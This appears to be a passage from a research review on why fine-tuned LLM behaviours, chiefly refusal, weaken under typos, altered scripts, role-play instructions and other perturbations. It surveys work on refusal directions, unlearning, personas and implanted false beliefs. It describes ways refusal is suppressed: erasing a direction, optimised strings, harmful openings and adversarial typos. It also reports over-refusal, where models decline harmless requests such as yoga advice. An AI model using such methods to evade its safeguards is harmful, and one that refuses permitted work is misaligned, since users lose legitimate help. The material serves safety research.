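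| Reasoning | Internal push during the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under the push | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under the push | No | 48% |

The original reasoning protected the refusal, since removing it made the push more effective. Reasoning written under the push also produced some of the effect without the push. In this model at least, refusal depends on both the written reasoning and the internal state, so a change to only one is less likely to undo it.

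None of these three studies used misspelled requests or dialect. Reasoning could make a model more robust to them if the model restates the request in standard spelling before answering or refusing, because the restatement would restore the familiar cue for refusing. Reasoning could also make a model less robust if its first sentence of reasoning determines whether it refuses and a typo changes that sentence.

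## Studies of what fine-tuning changes inside the model

Comparing a fine-tuned model's predictions with its base model's can't show whether fine-tuning replaced the computation behind the old behaviour or added a small one that alters its result. If the added computation is small and depends on familiar input, a misspelled request might fail to trigger it while the original computation still works.

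### A wrapper over an old ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for such a layer in small models trained on tasks so simple that the researchers knew what each model had learned. One task was to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, they trained the models far more on counting a's than b's, then fine-tuned them only to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so on those strings a model could succeed by counting the a's as before and adding one.

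If f is an ability from pretraining, the fine-tuned model in this case computes

g(f(x)),

where g is a small change to the result of f. The researchers call g a wrapper. Here f counts the a's and g adds one.

The model's old ability to count a's was largely intact after fine-tuning. When the learning rate had been low, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons (the network's individual units) made the model good at counting a's again and worse at counting b's. In most settings, a probe could still recover the number of a's from the model's internal states.

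Retraining on the original task also restored the ability. A model pretrained to count both a's and b's counted a's well again after 100 to 1,000 training steps, while one that had relied on the shortcut needed about 3,000. A comparison model, pretrained to count only b's, needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a's. Recovering a wrapped ability was therefore faster than learning it from scratch, but the difference was smaller than the pruning result might lead one to expect.

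In another experiment, closer to safety training, the researchers took models that wrote simple children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists. Two of the fine-tuned versions wrote twists in only 12% of stories, and 30 steps of retraining raised this to 56% and 44%. A control model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31%. The other four versions still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of stories before any retraining, so their quick recovery is weaker evidence.

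### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed that models lose fine-tuned behaviour first because of elasticity, their term for a model's tendency to return towards its pretraining behaviour when it is trained further.

Their argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A token to which a model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a model that predicts a dataset well can also compress it well. Ji and colleagues treat training as the joint compression of several datasets by a model with limited capacity. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ an even smaller set for further training. If γ₁ and γ₂ are normalised measures of compression on D₁ and D₂, their theorem states that

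dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with l = |D₃| / |D₂| and k = |D₁| / |D₂|.

Θ means that the two sides differ by at most a constant factor. As the amount of new data grows, compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. For the supervised fine-tuning of Olmo, k would be in the hundreds.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It assumes a vocabulary of only two tokens and independent datasets that each follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts account for much of the total probability. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the main theoretical limitation. The theorem also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas real training uses them one after another, which can give the latest data extra influence.

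The researchers saved snapshots of models during fine-tuning and trained each snapshot on the outputs of another. Training on an earlier snapshot's outputs gave a lower loss than training on a later one's in all 27 comparisons, though the closest pair of losses was 0.1719 and 0.1721. Some of the difference may arise because some snapshots' outputs are easier to predict than others.

They also fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost that safety faster. Safety initially dropped more steeply in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

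### From further training to altered inputs

Both groups changed the models' weights, whereas a typo doesn't change them. Ji and colleagues use "perturbation" to mean a small dataset for further training. Neither study tested misspelled or otherwise noisy input.

The wrapper finding can explain why typos can undo refusal only if refusal is a wrapper, which the counting and story experiments didn't test. The wrapper would also have to depend on cues that typos remove, and the older abilities would have to keep working on misspelled text.

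To explain why small input perturbations undo fine-tuned behaviour, elasticity would need the extra assumption that a small dataset changes a model's predictions only on inputs resembling that dataset. A fine-tuned model would then behave more like its base model on unfamiliar spellings, and the KL divergence between the two would shrink as typos increased. The assumption can't hold for all fine-tuned behaviour, because the models that Zheng and colleagues tested kept answering fluently when unusual token splits made their base models produce garbled text.

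### One direction for refusal

A model processes text in a series of layers. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

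r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

The result is a direction in that space. For a request x with activations h(x), the score

s(x) = h(x) · r / |r|

measures how far the model's state lies along it. This score is a natural candidate for the internal score in the threshold picture of refusal.

The researchers tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. When they erased the direction from a model's activations, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests, while its scores on general knowledge and maths barely changed. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, as when Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) permanently strengthened a similar direction, and all nine safety-trained models in their main test refused more harmful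 requests.

Arditi and colleagues also added strings to harmful requests and measured the signal along the refusal direction in a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights. A random string left the signal high, but a string optimised to defeat refusal lowered it to about the level of harmless requests. The optimised string also drew attention away from the request in the parts of the model that contributed most to the signal. The test covered only one model and one optimised string, but the result for random strings fits the noise experiments on Llama 3, where inserting strings had much less effect than changing characters inside the request.

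*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) located the refusal signal more precisely using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. The features linked to refusal were most active on the chat-template tokens at the end of the prompt, and harmful words earlier in the prompt seemed to activate them.

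Describing refusal with a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, built from a shared core and features specific to the category. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that removing one direction from Llama 3.1 8B cut its refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. Refusals of harmless requests varied with the task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and no single direction captured them well.

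### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Pushing a model's activations along the harmfulness direction led it to classify harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that classification. Even without intervention, a model can refuse an instruction that it internally classifies as harmless.

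*Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, measured harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the template tokens after it. It also reports that a model can still represent a request as harmful when an attack has suppressed its refusal.

Several studies from 2026 support the separation between detecting harm and refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model and found that harmful and harmless requests differed most in the middle layers, along a direction shared by all the languages tested. The change that accompanied refusal came in later layers and was nearly perpendicular to that direction, so a model could detect harm equally well in two languages but refuse less often in one of them. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about languages with little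 training data. Poor comprehension may therefore explain less of the failure in those languages than weak performance on ordinary tasks would suggest.

The refusal direction is much stronger in some models than in others. When *Knowing without Acting* (2026) added it to harmless prompts from one dataset, Llama 3.1 refused 96% of them, Mistral 7B 42% and Qwen 2.5 18%.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested whether a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights needed alarming words to detect harm, by rewriting 120 harmful requests without them. The model still refused all 120 and its internal harm score didn't change, so it didn't need the words to detect harm. The words evidently did contribute to over-refusal, since the model also refused 59% of harmless requests that contained them, even though those requests had low harm scores. Because the model refused every harmful request before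 and after the rewriting, the test might have missed a small weakening of refusal.

### The two signals under noise

The separation leads to a test of the four explanations for a lost refusal. Researchers can measure both signals on a clean request and on a misspelled copy that the model answers:

| Harm signal | Refusal signal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Falls sharply | Response not triggered |
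| Stays high | Falls slightly, from just above the cutoff | Refusal near a threshold |
| Falls | Falls | Input not understood |
| Stays high | Stays high | Rare failure found by repeated tries |

The third row needs a further check, such as asking the model to restate the request, because the model might interpret the words correctly without representing the request as harmful.

No published experiment appears to have measured both signals on the same misspelled requests. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) came closest in *Latent Undertow*, which studied how ordinary typing errors affect probes. They replaced letters with those on neighbouring keys, keeping the number of tokens the same. At the typo, the activations of three open models rotated by an average of 43 to 56 degrees. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of that rotation remained.

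The researchers then trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious requests from the activations at the end of the user's message. The probe detected 97.4% of malicious requests on clean text, with its cutoff set to give 1% false alarms. After an average of 3.3 small edits per message, several of them near the end, it detected 85.4%. The chance that a malicious request scored higher than a harmless one fell only from 99.8% to 99.25%. Reading the activations a few tokens later reduced the drop in detection from 12 percentage points to 0.6.

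So the information about harm had mostly survived, and the probe failed largely because it read one disturbed position. For light typos, this is evidence against the idea that the model no longer recognises harmful requests. David and colleagues also report that Llama answered a malicious request after they mistyped every second word, although its meaning was still clear. The typos seem to have kept the request from triggering a refusal, but this is a single example, and they didn't measure the refusal direction.

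Typos may impair recognition more when they occur in the most important words. David and colleagues cite an experiment in which altering only the harmful keywords in requests lowered a probe's accuracy from about 95% to 80% on four open models. A probe trained on clean text can also fail because the activations have shifted, even if the model can still use the information.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to measure how far typos change a model's internal state. The first model tested was a small version of GPT-2 trained only on typo-free stories. Each character was its own token, so typos couldn't change how the text was split. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in one middle layer than on clean text. The number rose almost steadily with the share of misspelled words.

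Llama 3.1 8B also had extra active features, and its accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when only 5% of the words had typos. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from 2025, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. Both losses are larger than the one Romanou and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.5 on MMLU, so the damage depends heavily on the model and the test. The extra features show that the models processed the typos as unusual input, but counting features doesn't establish whether recognition of harm or the refusal signal changed.

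Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, approached the question through behaviour. The study sent 300 harmful requests to five small open models in plain text and six altered forms. A judge labelled each of the 10,500 replies as harmful compliance, a safe response, a failure to understand, or unclear. These are the results for four of the seven forms:

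| Form of the request | Harmful compliance | Failure to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 0.3% |
| With invisible characters | 17.2% | 0.7% |
| With look-alike letters from other alphabets | 16.9% | 6.3% |
| With digits in place of letters | 2.4% | 36.5% |

Replacing letters with digits in the requests made the models seem much safer, mostly because the models no longer understood them. Of the 343 replies that were harmful when the requests were in plain text, 242 became failures to understand and only 67 became safe responses.

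No altered form raised compliance overall, unlike in the experiments on random character noise. But Maddula sampled each prompt only once, and some of the altered forms also added emojis or a question frame. One model, Mistral 7B, produced 85% of the harmful replies. The judge tended to label more replies as failures to understand than a human annotator did, especially for digit substitutions, so the true share of such failures may be lower.

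### How the training method affects where refusal happens

If refusal depends on a few components, disturbing one of them might undo it. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested whether the training method affects how many components refusal depends on. They fine-tuned three base models with supervised examples, with examples that included reasoning before the decision, and with ORPO, a form of preference training. They then swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts to see which attention heads and feed-forward blocks (which process each token separately) affected refusal most.

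| Model and training | Where the effect on refusal lay | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | Mainly one attention head | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | Mainly one feed-forward block | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO | Spread over feed-forward blocks | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, supervised | Spread evenly | 44.2% | 36.0% |
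| Gemma 2 9B, with reasoning | Uneven, mainly feed-forward blocks | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ORPO | Spread evenly | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, supervised | Mainly feed-forward blocks | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | Mainly feed-forward blocks | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, ORPO | Mainly feed-forward blocks | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Training method clearly mattered, but no method spread refusal across the network in every model. Whether refusal looked spread out also depended on how it was measured. In Llama, training with reasoning made the refusal direction grow gradually across layers, with no sharp peak, but a single feed-forward block still had by far the largest effect on refusal.

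The concentration of refusal within the model also predicted robustness poorly. Supervised training and ORPO both spread refusal evenly through Gemma, but attacks succeeded 44.2% of the time after supervised training and 3.4% after ORPO. The training data may explain part of this gap. ORPO used 11,179 prompts based on a safety dataset, while the other methods used 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 ordinary ones. None of the attacks tested the effect of simple typing errors.

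Finding where a behaviour can be changed doesn't prove that the model stores it there. Nguyen and colleagues reduced attack success by 18.8 points when they pushed the reasoning-trained Gemma towards refusal in the layers where the refusal direction was strongest, but by only 5.8 points when they did so in the layers that had the largest effect on refusal in the swapping test.

Probes have a different weakness, because they can detect differences that the model doesn't use. Maskey and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish correct refusals from over-refusals, and it was almost perfect from the first layer. They suspect it was detecting differences in wording between the datasets.

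Control by a single direction also doesn't make refusal superficial. A model could assess a request thoroughly, however it is spelled, and still express its decision through one direction. Erasing that direction would stop the refusal, but it wouldn't show that typos work the same way. A more direct test would be to take misspelled harmful requests that the model answers and raise only the refusal signal to its level on the correctly spelled versions. If the model then refused them but still answered equally misspelled harmless requests, the typos probably worked by weakening that signal.

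## Tests on fine-tuned tasks, personas and implanted beliefs

Some people want to break a model's refusals, and they can try many alterations and keep the ones that work. The weakness they find may therefore come as much from their search as from fine-tuning. Few people have a reason to attack most other fine-tuned behaviour, such as sorting customer emails. If typing errors also undo that skill, fine-tuning in general probably causes the weakness.

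### Text classifiers and typing errors

Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, compared a released model with their own fine-tuned version of it under the same noise. The model, Laya, is small and doesn't write text. It reads a passage, a question and a list of possible answers, and gives each answer a probability. The researchers fine-tuned it on 2,818 examples, including 1,145 customer-support messages sorted into 12 topics, and tested both versions on 195 new messages. As a control, they trained a much simpler classifier, which only counts words and short strings of letters, on the same support messages. These are the shares of messages sorted correctly:

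| Change to the message | Released Laya | Fine-tuned Laya | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 92.8% | 88.2% |
| 5% of characters edited | 64.6% | 88.7% | 87.2% |
| 15% of characters edited | 50.3% | 77.4% | 87.7% |
| All capitals | 47.2% | 76.9% | 88.2% |
| Second half removed | 59.5% | 81.5% | 85.6% |

The advantage from fine-tuning grew from 19.5 points on clean text (92.8 vs. 73.3) to 27.1 points with 15% of characters edited (77.4 vs. 50.3). If the new skill had worked only on clean text, this advantage would have shrunk as the noise increased.

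If the edits fall at random, changing 15% of characters alters about 56% of five-letter words. Yet the simple classifier lost only half a point, so the messages still contained enough information to sort them. Evidently, training on clean examples doesn't have to produce a fragile classifier. The problem seems to be how Laya processes misspelled words, with or without the extra fine-tuning.

The growing advantage is less impressive than it looks, because a loss in points depends on where a model starts. Suppose that the threshold picture applies to sorting too, and that the internal scores follow a normal distribution. A share p of correct answers then corresponds to

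z = Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the number of standard deviations by which the average score exceeds the cutoff. The heavier noise lowered z by 0.61 for the released version and by 0.71 for the fine-tuned one. By this measure it disturbed them about equally, and the released version lost more points because more of its messages were near the cutoff.

Results from one small model prove little. The advantage grew by 7.6 points, which amounts to about 15 messages, and another language model wrote and labelled all the messages. The developer had also already trained the released version to choose between written options, so it isn't a base model.

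A larger test of the same family, in Brom and Li's *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), had a similar result. The model had to sort 1,000 short requests in each of two languages by what the user wanted. The added typing errors imitated slips on a keyboard, and the heaviest noise also swapped neighbouring words and removed punctuation and accents.

| Language and version of Laya | Clean | Typos in 10% of words | Typos in 20% of words, plus other noise |
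|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, released | 73.2% | 68.6% | 63.6% |
| Portuguese, fine-tuned | 97.3% | 94.4% | 93.0% |
| English, released | 81.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |
| English, fine-tuned | 97.3% | 94.9% | 91.6% |

Under the heaviest noise, the advantage from fine-tuning grew from 24.1 to 29.4 points in Portuguese and from 15.7 to 19.0 in English. But z fell further for the fine-tuned version in both languages (in English, by 0.55 compared with 0.30). Fine-tuning on clean text gave the model a skill that mostly survived typing errors, but it didn't make the model less sensitive to them. On clean English text, fine-tuned Laya was 1.2 points more accurate than Jev, a commercial model not tuned for the task, but under the heaviest noise it was 2.7 points less accurate.

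Brom and Li also compared random typos with typos chosen by an attacker. Random typos in 10% of words lowered the fine-tuned version's score in Portuguese by 2.9 points. When the researchers instead searched for the most damaging typo in each of 200 requests, that single typo changed 27.5% of the fine-tuned version's decisions and 69% of the released version's. Ordinary typing errors therefore do weaken a fine-tuned skill, but deliberately chosen ones are far more damaging. The decisions that flipped had a median probability of 0.9999 before the attack, so the model's confidence did not show which decisions were vulnerable.

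Fine-tuning only in Portuguese also raised accuracy in every other language and regional variety tested, by at least 14.9 points. But accuracy still varied widely, and the fine-tuned model was 40.2 points less accurate in Amharic than in English.

### Unlearned facts and altered questions

Researchers have tested other fine-tuned behaviours mostly with larger changes, many of which alter the meaning of the input as well as its form:

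| Fine-tuned behaviour | Change to the input | Is it still the same request? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting texts | Typing errors | Yes |
| Withholding an unlearned fact | Different script or wording | Yes |
| Withholding an unlearned fact | Different language | Yes, but nearly every word changes |
| Giving unsafe or flattering advice | New topic | No |
| Keeping to a persona | Instruction to drop it | No |
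| Treating a false claim as true | Indirect questions, challenges, debate | No |
| Making ethical choices | Instruction to play an unethical role | No |

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a fact from a model, for example because the fact is private. As with refusal, the model stops giving an answer it used to give. If the fact is gone, rephrasing the question shouldn't bring the answer back.

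Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, came closest to testing misspelled questions. They taught a model facts about invented authors, then made it unlearn them using questions in Hindi written in Latin letters. In one example, the probability the model gave the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in Hindi's own script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The same gap appeared in reverse when the unlearning used Hindi script. Changing the script keeps the words but replaces every letter, so it changes the tokens much more than a typo does.

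Rewording the question had a smaller effect. After unlearning, the probability of one author's name was 0.827 when the question began "Tell me" and 0.621 when it began "What is".

To compare languages, Skow and colleagues measured how much of the learned access remained. Let p_FT be the probability of the correct answer before unlearning, p_U the probability afterwards, and p_O the probability in a model that never saw the fact. The remaining access is

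R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O),

which is 0 after perfect unlearning and 1 if nothing has changed. The researchers applied three unlearning methods to models that had each learned the facts in one language. In that language, the methods removed between 97% and 100% of the access. When both question and answer were in another language, a method called RMU removed 64% on average and SimNPO 82%. A third method, GradDiff, removed 110%, pushing the answers below the level of a model that had never seen them, which suggests damage as well as forgetting. These figures measure the probability of a supplied answer, so a model with some remaining access wouldn't necessarily write the answer by itself.

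Unlearning can also be tied to particular words. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), researchers trained models to forget the Challenger disaster. All but one of the methods left the model giving wrong or garbled answers to an unrelated question containing the word "Challenger". Three methods that seemed to work on a standard test also failed badly when the questions were reversed or indirect. If a word triggers the forgetting, misspelling that word might prevent it, much as a typo in an alarming word might prevent a refusal.

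Other methods hold up better. *TULIP* (2026) reports that when questions about invented authors were reworded, forgetting dropped sharply with SimNPO and the related method NPO, but not with its own method, which changes the internal states from which the fact can be read. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) found that forgetting stayed nearly complete under official paraphrases in two diffusion language models. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method kept hazardous knowledge suppressed when the questions were in Chinese, Spanish or Russian. These results are evidence that fine-tuning can suppress knowledge across more than one wording, although each comes from the method's own developers.

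Some failures appear only when the question changes in more than form. *ShadowBench* (2026) asked models about people they had supposedly forgotten, without using those people's names. The models often worked out the names of famous people while reasoning, then continued from there. They never worked out the names of obscure people, yet still answered 60% to 90% of the questions about them correctly. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that persuasive framing can change the recall of unlearned facts several-fold compared with a direct question.

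Earlier work had retrieved unlearned facts through ordinary random sampling, without changing the question, so *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes such sampling among its recovery tests. No published study appears to have tested unlearning with ordinary misspellings.

### Personas on new topics

A persona is a consistent manner or attitude, such as flattery, that a model shows across many tasks. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) examined how far a persona spreads beyond the topic used to train it. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on either unsafe or excessively flattering answers about one topic, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared on other topics, such as home repairs or finance.

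The rate on the training topic predicted the rate on a new topic quite well. Using the transformation Φ⁻¹ from the threshold picture, the relationship was close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_trained).

For illustration, if α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, a model that behaves unsafely in 50% of replies on the training topic would do so in 31% on the new one, and a model that does so in 84% on the training topic would do so in 50% on the new one. For each pair of topics, results from models of different sizes and families fell close to the same line. When the researchers fitted a line to four models and used it to predict the fifth model's results, the line explained a median of 94% of the variation for flattery but only 67% for unsafe advice.

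Most training choices, including the learning rate and the number of examples, moved models along the line without changing its slope. The choice of which layers to train did change the slope. Unsafe advice spread less from medicine to home repairs when training updated only the last three layers (slope 0.37) than when it updated only the first three (0.63). The choice of layers made no difference for flattery, which was about as common on new topics as on the training topic.

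The new questions were in ordinary English, so the experiment changed the content of the input but not its form. It shows that a fine-tuned behaviour can extend well beyond its training examples, but it did not test typos. The method could easily be adapted to do so by making p_new the rate on misspelled questions. If typos lowered every internal score by the same amount, β would be 1 and only α would fall. A slope β below 1 would mean that stronger training on clean text raises the score less on misspelled text than on clean text. The two versions of Laya that Brom and Li tested under the heaviest noise give slopes of about 0.76 in English and 0.86 in Portuguese, but a line can be drawn through any two points, so a real test would need many more models.

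### Personas under instructions to drop them

Developers also deliberately train chatbots to have particular personas. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open method for this in *Open Character Training* and tested how robust the resulting personas were. They trained 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones, into three models with 4 to 8 billion weights.

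For each persona, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements describing traits such as a willingness to tease the user gently. A larger model followed these statements while answering a set of prompts, and the model in training answered the same prompts without them. The researchers then used DPO to train the second model to prefer the larger model's replies. The partly trained model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on all of them.

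To test the personas, the researchers took 500 prompts and added eight different instructions to stop role-playing and answer naturally. A separate classifier then predicted which persona had produced each reply. They ran the same test on two alternatives, a system prompt describing the persona and activation steering, which adds a direction associated with the persona to the model's activations.

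Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering was much more robust on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Fine-tuning had the best average across the three models, and the further stage improved it. Another model judged the fine-tuned replies more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons.

These instructions are short, but they aren't small perturbations in the way typos are, because they change the requested behaviour. A model that drops its persona when told to may simply be following instructions. But the test does show which manner the model treats as natural.

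A second test is closer to the work on shallow alignment. The original model, without the persona, answered a question, and the fine-tuned model then continued the conversation after the user wrote "Tell me more". After DPO alone, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) was 0.79 on Llama, 0.66 on Qwen and 0.84 on Gemma. The full method raised these scores to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. After DPO alone, an earlier reply in the ordinary style sometimes caused the model to return to that style, much as many models continue with harmful content when given a harmful opening. Further training made this rarer. Neither test included misspellings, unusual token splits or dialect.

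### Implanted facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, made models treat false claims as true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, and measured how deeply the models believed them. They defined belief depth as the extent to which a model uses the claim in tasks only indirectly related to it, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

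They compared three ways of implanting 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B. The first stated the claim persuasively in a system prompt, and the second edited specific weights. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbooks, that were consistent with the claim, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text.

| Test | System prompt | Edited weights | Synthetic documents |
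|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in related tasks and estimates | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly |
| Keeps to it under challenge and debate | Often gives way | Weak | Mostly |
| Looks true to an ordinary probe | Mostly | Not reliably | Mostly |

The document-trained models used the false baking temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and kept making the false claims when told that someone had just trained them on something false. Longer reasoning before answering didn't consistently weaken the claims in a reasoning model trained the same way.

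The main failures came from claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage containing it. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, identified most of the implanted claims and missed only highly plausible ones about recent events. The probe may have detected peculiarities of the invented documents, so this result doesn't prove that the model treats the other claims as false.

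The study did include one large change of form. The model was trained on documents, and the claims carried over to conversations and programming tasks. Training on varied documents worked better than training on paraphrases of a single description, so the variety probably helped. Most of the other tests changed what the model had to do with the claim. Since the model kept the claims in those tests, a typo in a question about cakes seems unlikely to restore the old temperature, though Slocum and colleagues didn't try it.

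### Ethical training under role-play instructions

The largest perturbations are in Singh (2026), *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, where the input includes an instruction to abandon the trained behaviour. Singh used reinforcement learning on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. One version rewarded ethical actions and another sound moral reasoning, as judged by a second model. The tests used stories with four possible actions, scored from 0 to 1 for harm, deception and similar faults. Before each story, Singh could add an instruction to take on an unethical outlook or role.

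The main experiment used Gemma 2 27B and 205 stories. During training, a quarter of the games included such instructions, but none named a fictional character. In this table, lower scores are more ethical:

| Training | No added instruction | Average rise over five instructions | Unnamed fictional role | Named fictional character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.298 | 0.280 |
| Random rewards | 0.062 | 0.168 | 0.297 | 0.282 |
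| Rewards for ethical actions | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.197 |
| Rewards for moral reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.048 | 0.167 |

The model given random rewards serves as a control. It was trained on the same kinds of hostile instructions with the same procedure but became no more resistant, so exposure alone doesn't explain the improvement. The resistant model was less accurate on simple yes-or-no moral questions, scoring about 11 points below the untrained model's 78%. In a smaller experiment, the results for Llama 3.1 8B were too uncertain to confirm the effect.

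The trained models were still much less ethical when playing a named character. Their training had included unnamed roles but not these characters. Singh found the same difference in models trained without any role instructions, so narrow input coverage is a less likely explanation than pretraining, where models learn whole patterns of behaviour for famous characters. An instruction to play one gives the model something else to imitate, whereas a typo can only obscure what is already in the request.

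## Trials of training on perturbed and corrupted examples

If fine-tuning on clean text leaves a disposition weak on misspelled text, an obvious remedy is to put misspelled text into the training data. Researchers call this data augmentation, but they use the same name for a quite different remedy that corrupts the answer and leaves the prompt alone:

| Remedy | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
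|---|---|---|
| Altered prompt | A misspelled harmful request | The refusal it gives when the spelling is correct |
| Bad start | A correctly spelled harmful request and the opening of a harmful answer | A refusal |

Altered prompts should improve input coverage, and bad starts should improve output depth.

### Typing errors in the training data

Typos in the training data seem to do little harm. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three small or medium-sized models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, either by putting typos into about a tenth of the words in the input or by replacing the correct answer with a wrong one. These are the scores for the two larger models at the highest level of noise (each task has its own scale):

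| Task and model | Clean training data | Typos in the input | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Qwen2 0.5B | 94.4 | 94.2 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment, Llama 2 7B | 94.1 | 94.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions, Qwen2 0.5B | 68.0 | 69.6 | 49.7 |
| Questions, Llama 2 7B | 85.7 | 83.7 | 73.9 |
| Translation, Qwen2 0.5B | 44.8 | 44.5 | 42.7 |
| Translation, Llama 2 7B | 52.0 | 52.0 | 50.4 |

Typos sometimes raised a score slightly, which the researchers interpreted as a mild benefit. I think most of these gains were due to chance. GPT-2 scored about 35 on question answering with fewer typos and 44 with the most, which looks more like an unusual run than a real improvement.

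These scores measure any harm from training on typos, but not whether it helps on misspelled input. The best evidence of a benefit is still Steger and colleagues' word-puzzle experiment, in which training on varied token splits removed nearly all of the performance loss on random splits.

### Robust training with LoRA

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, trained models to give similar summaries of clean and perturbed articles. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's original weights and learns a small correction to them. If W₀ is a table of original weights, the fine-tuned version is

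W = W₀ + BAᵀ,

where B and A are narrow tables with only r columns each. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A contain about 131,000 between them, less than 1% as many.

Because LoRA keeps the original weights separate from the correction, it is easy to write down how a typo affects each. Let H be the model's representation of the clean text and ε the change that a typo makes to it. One step of the computation then gives

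(H + ε)(W₀ + BAᵀ) = HW₀ + HBAᵀ + εW₀ + εBAᵀ.

HBAᵀ is what fine-tuning contributes on clean text, and εBAᵀ is the change the typo causes in that contribution. If the two nearly cancel, the typo has undone the effect of fine-tuning at this step, even though the original weights still work on the text. Li and colleagues worry mainly that a large correction will amplify the disturbance, so they penalise the size of B and A. But the penalty shrinks both terms, so it can't by itself protect what fine-tuning added.

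Their method, S²R², also compares the model's representations of the two summaries piece by piece, giving extra weight to the piece whose meaning shifts most. A summary can stay almost the same overall and still get a key number wrong. They compared S²R² with two older methods, R3F and SMART, which look at the output as a whole. The table shows how much perturbing the article changed a standard score for overlap with a reference summary:

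| Model and articles | Perturbation | R3F | SMART | S²R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
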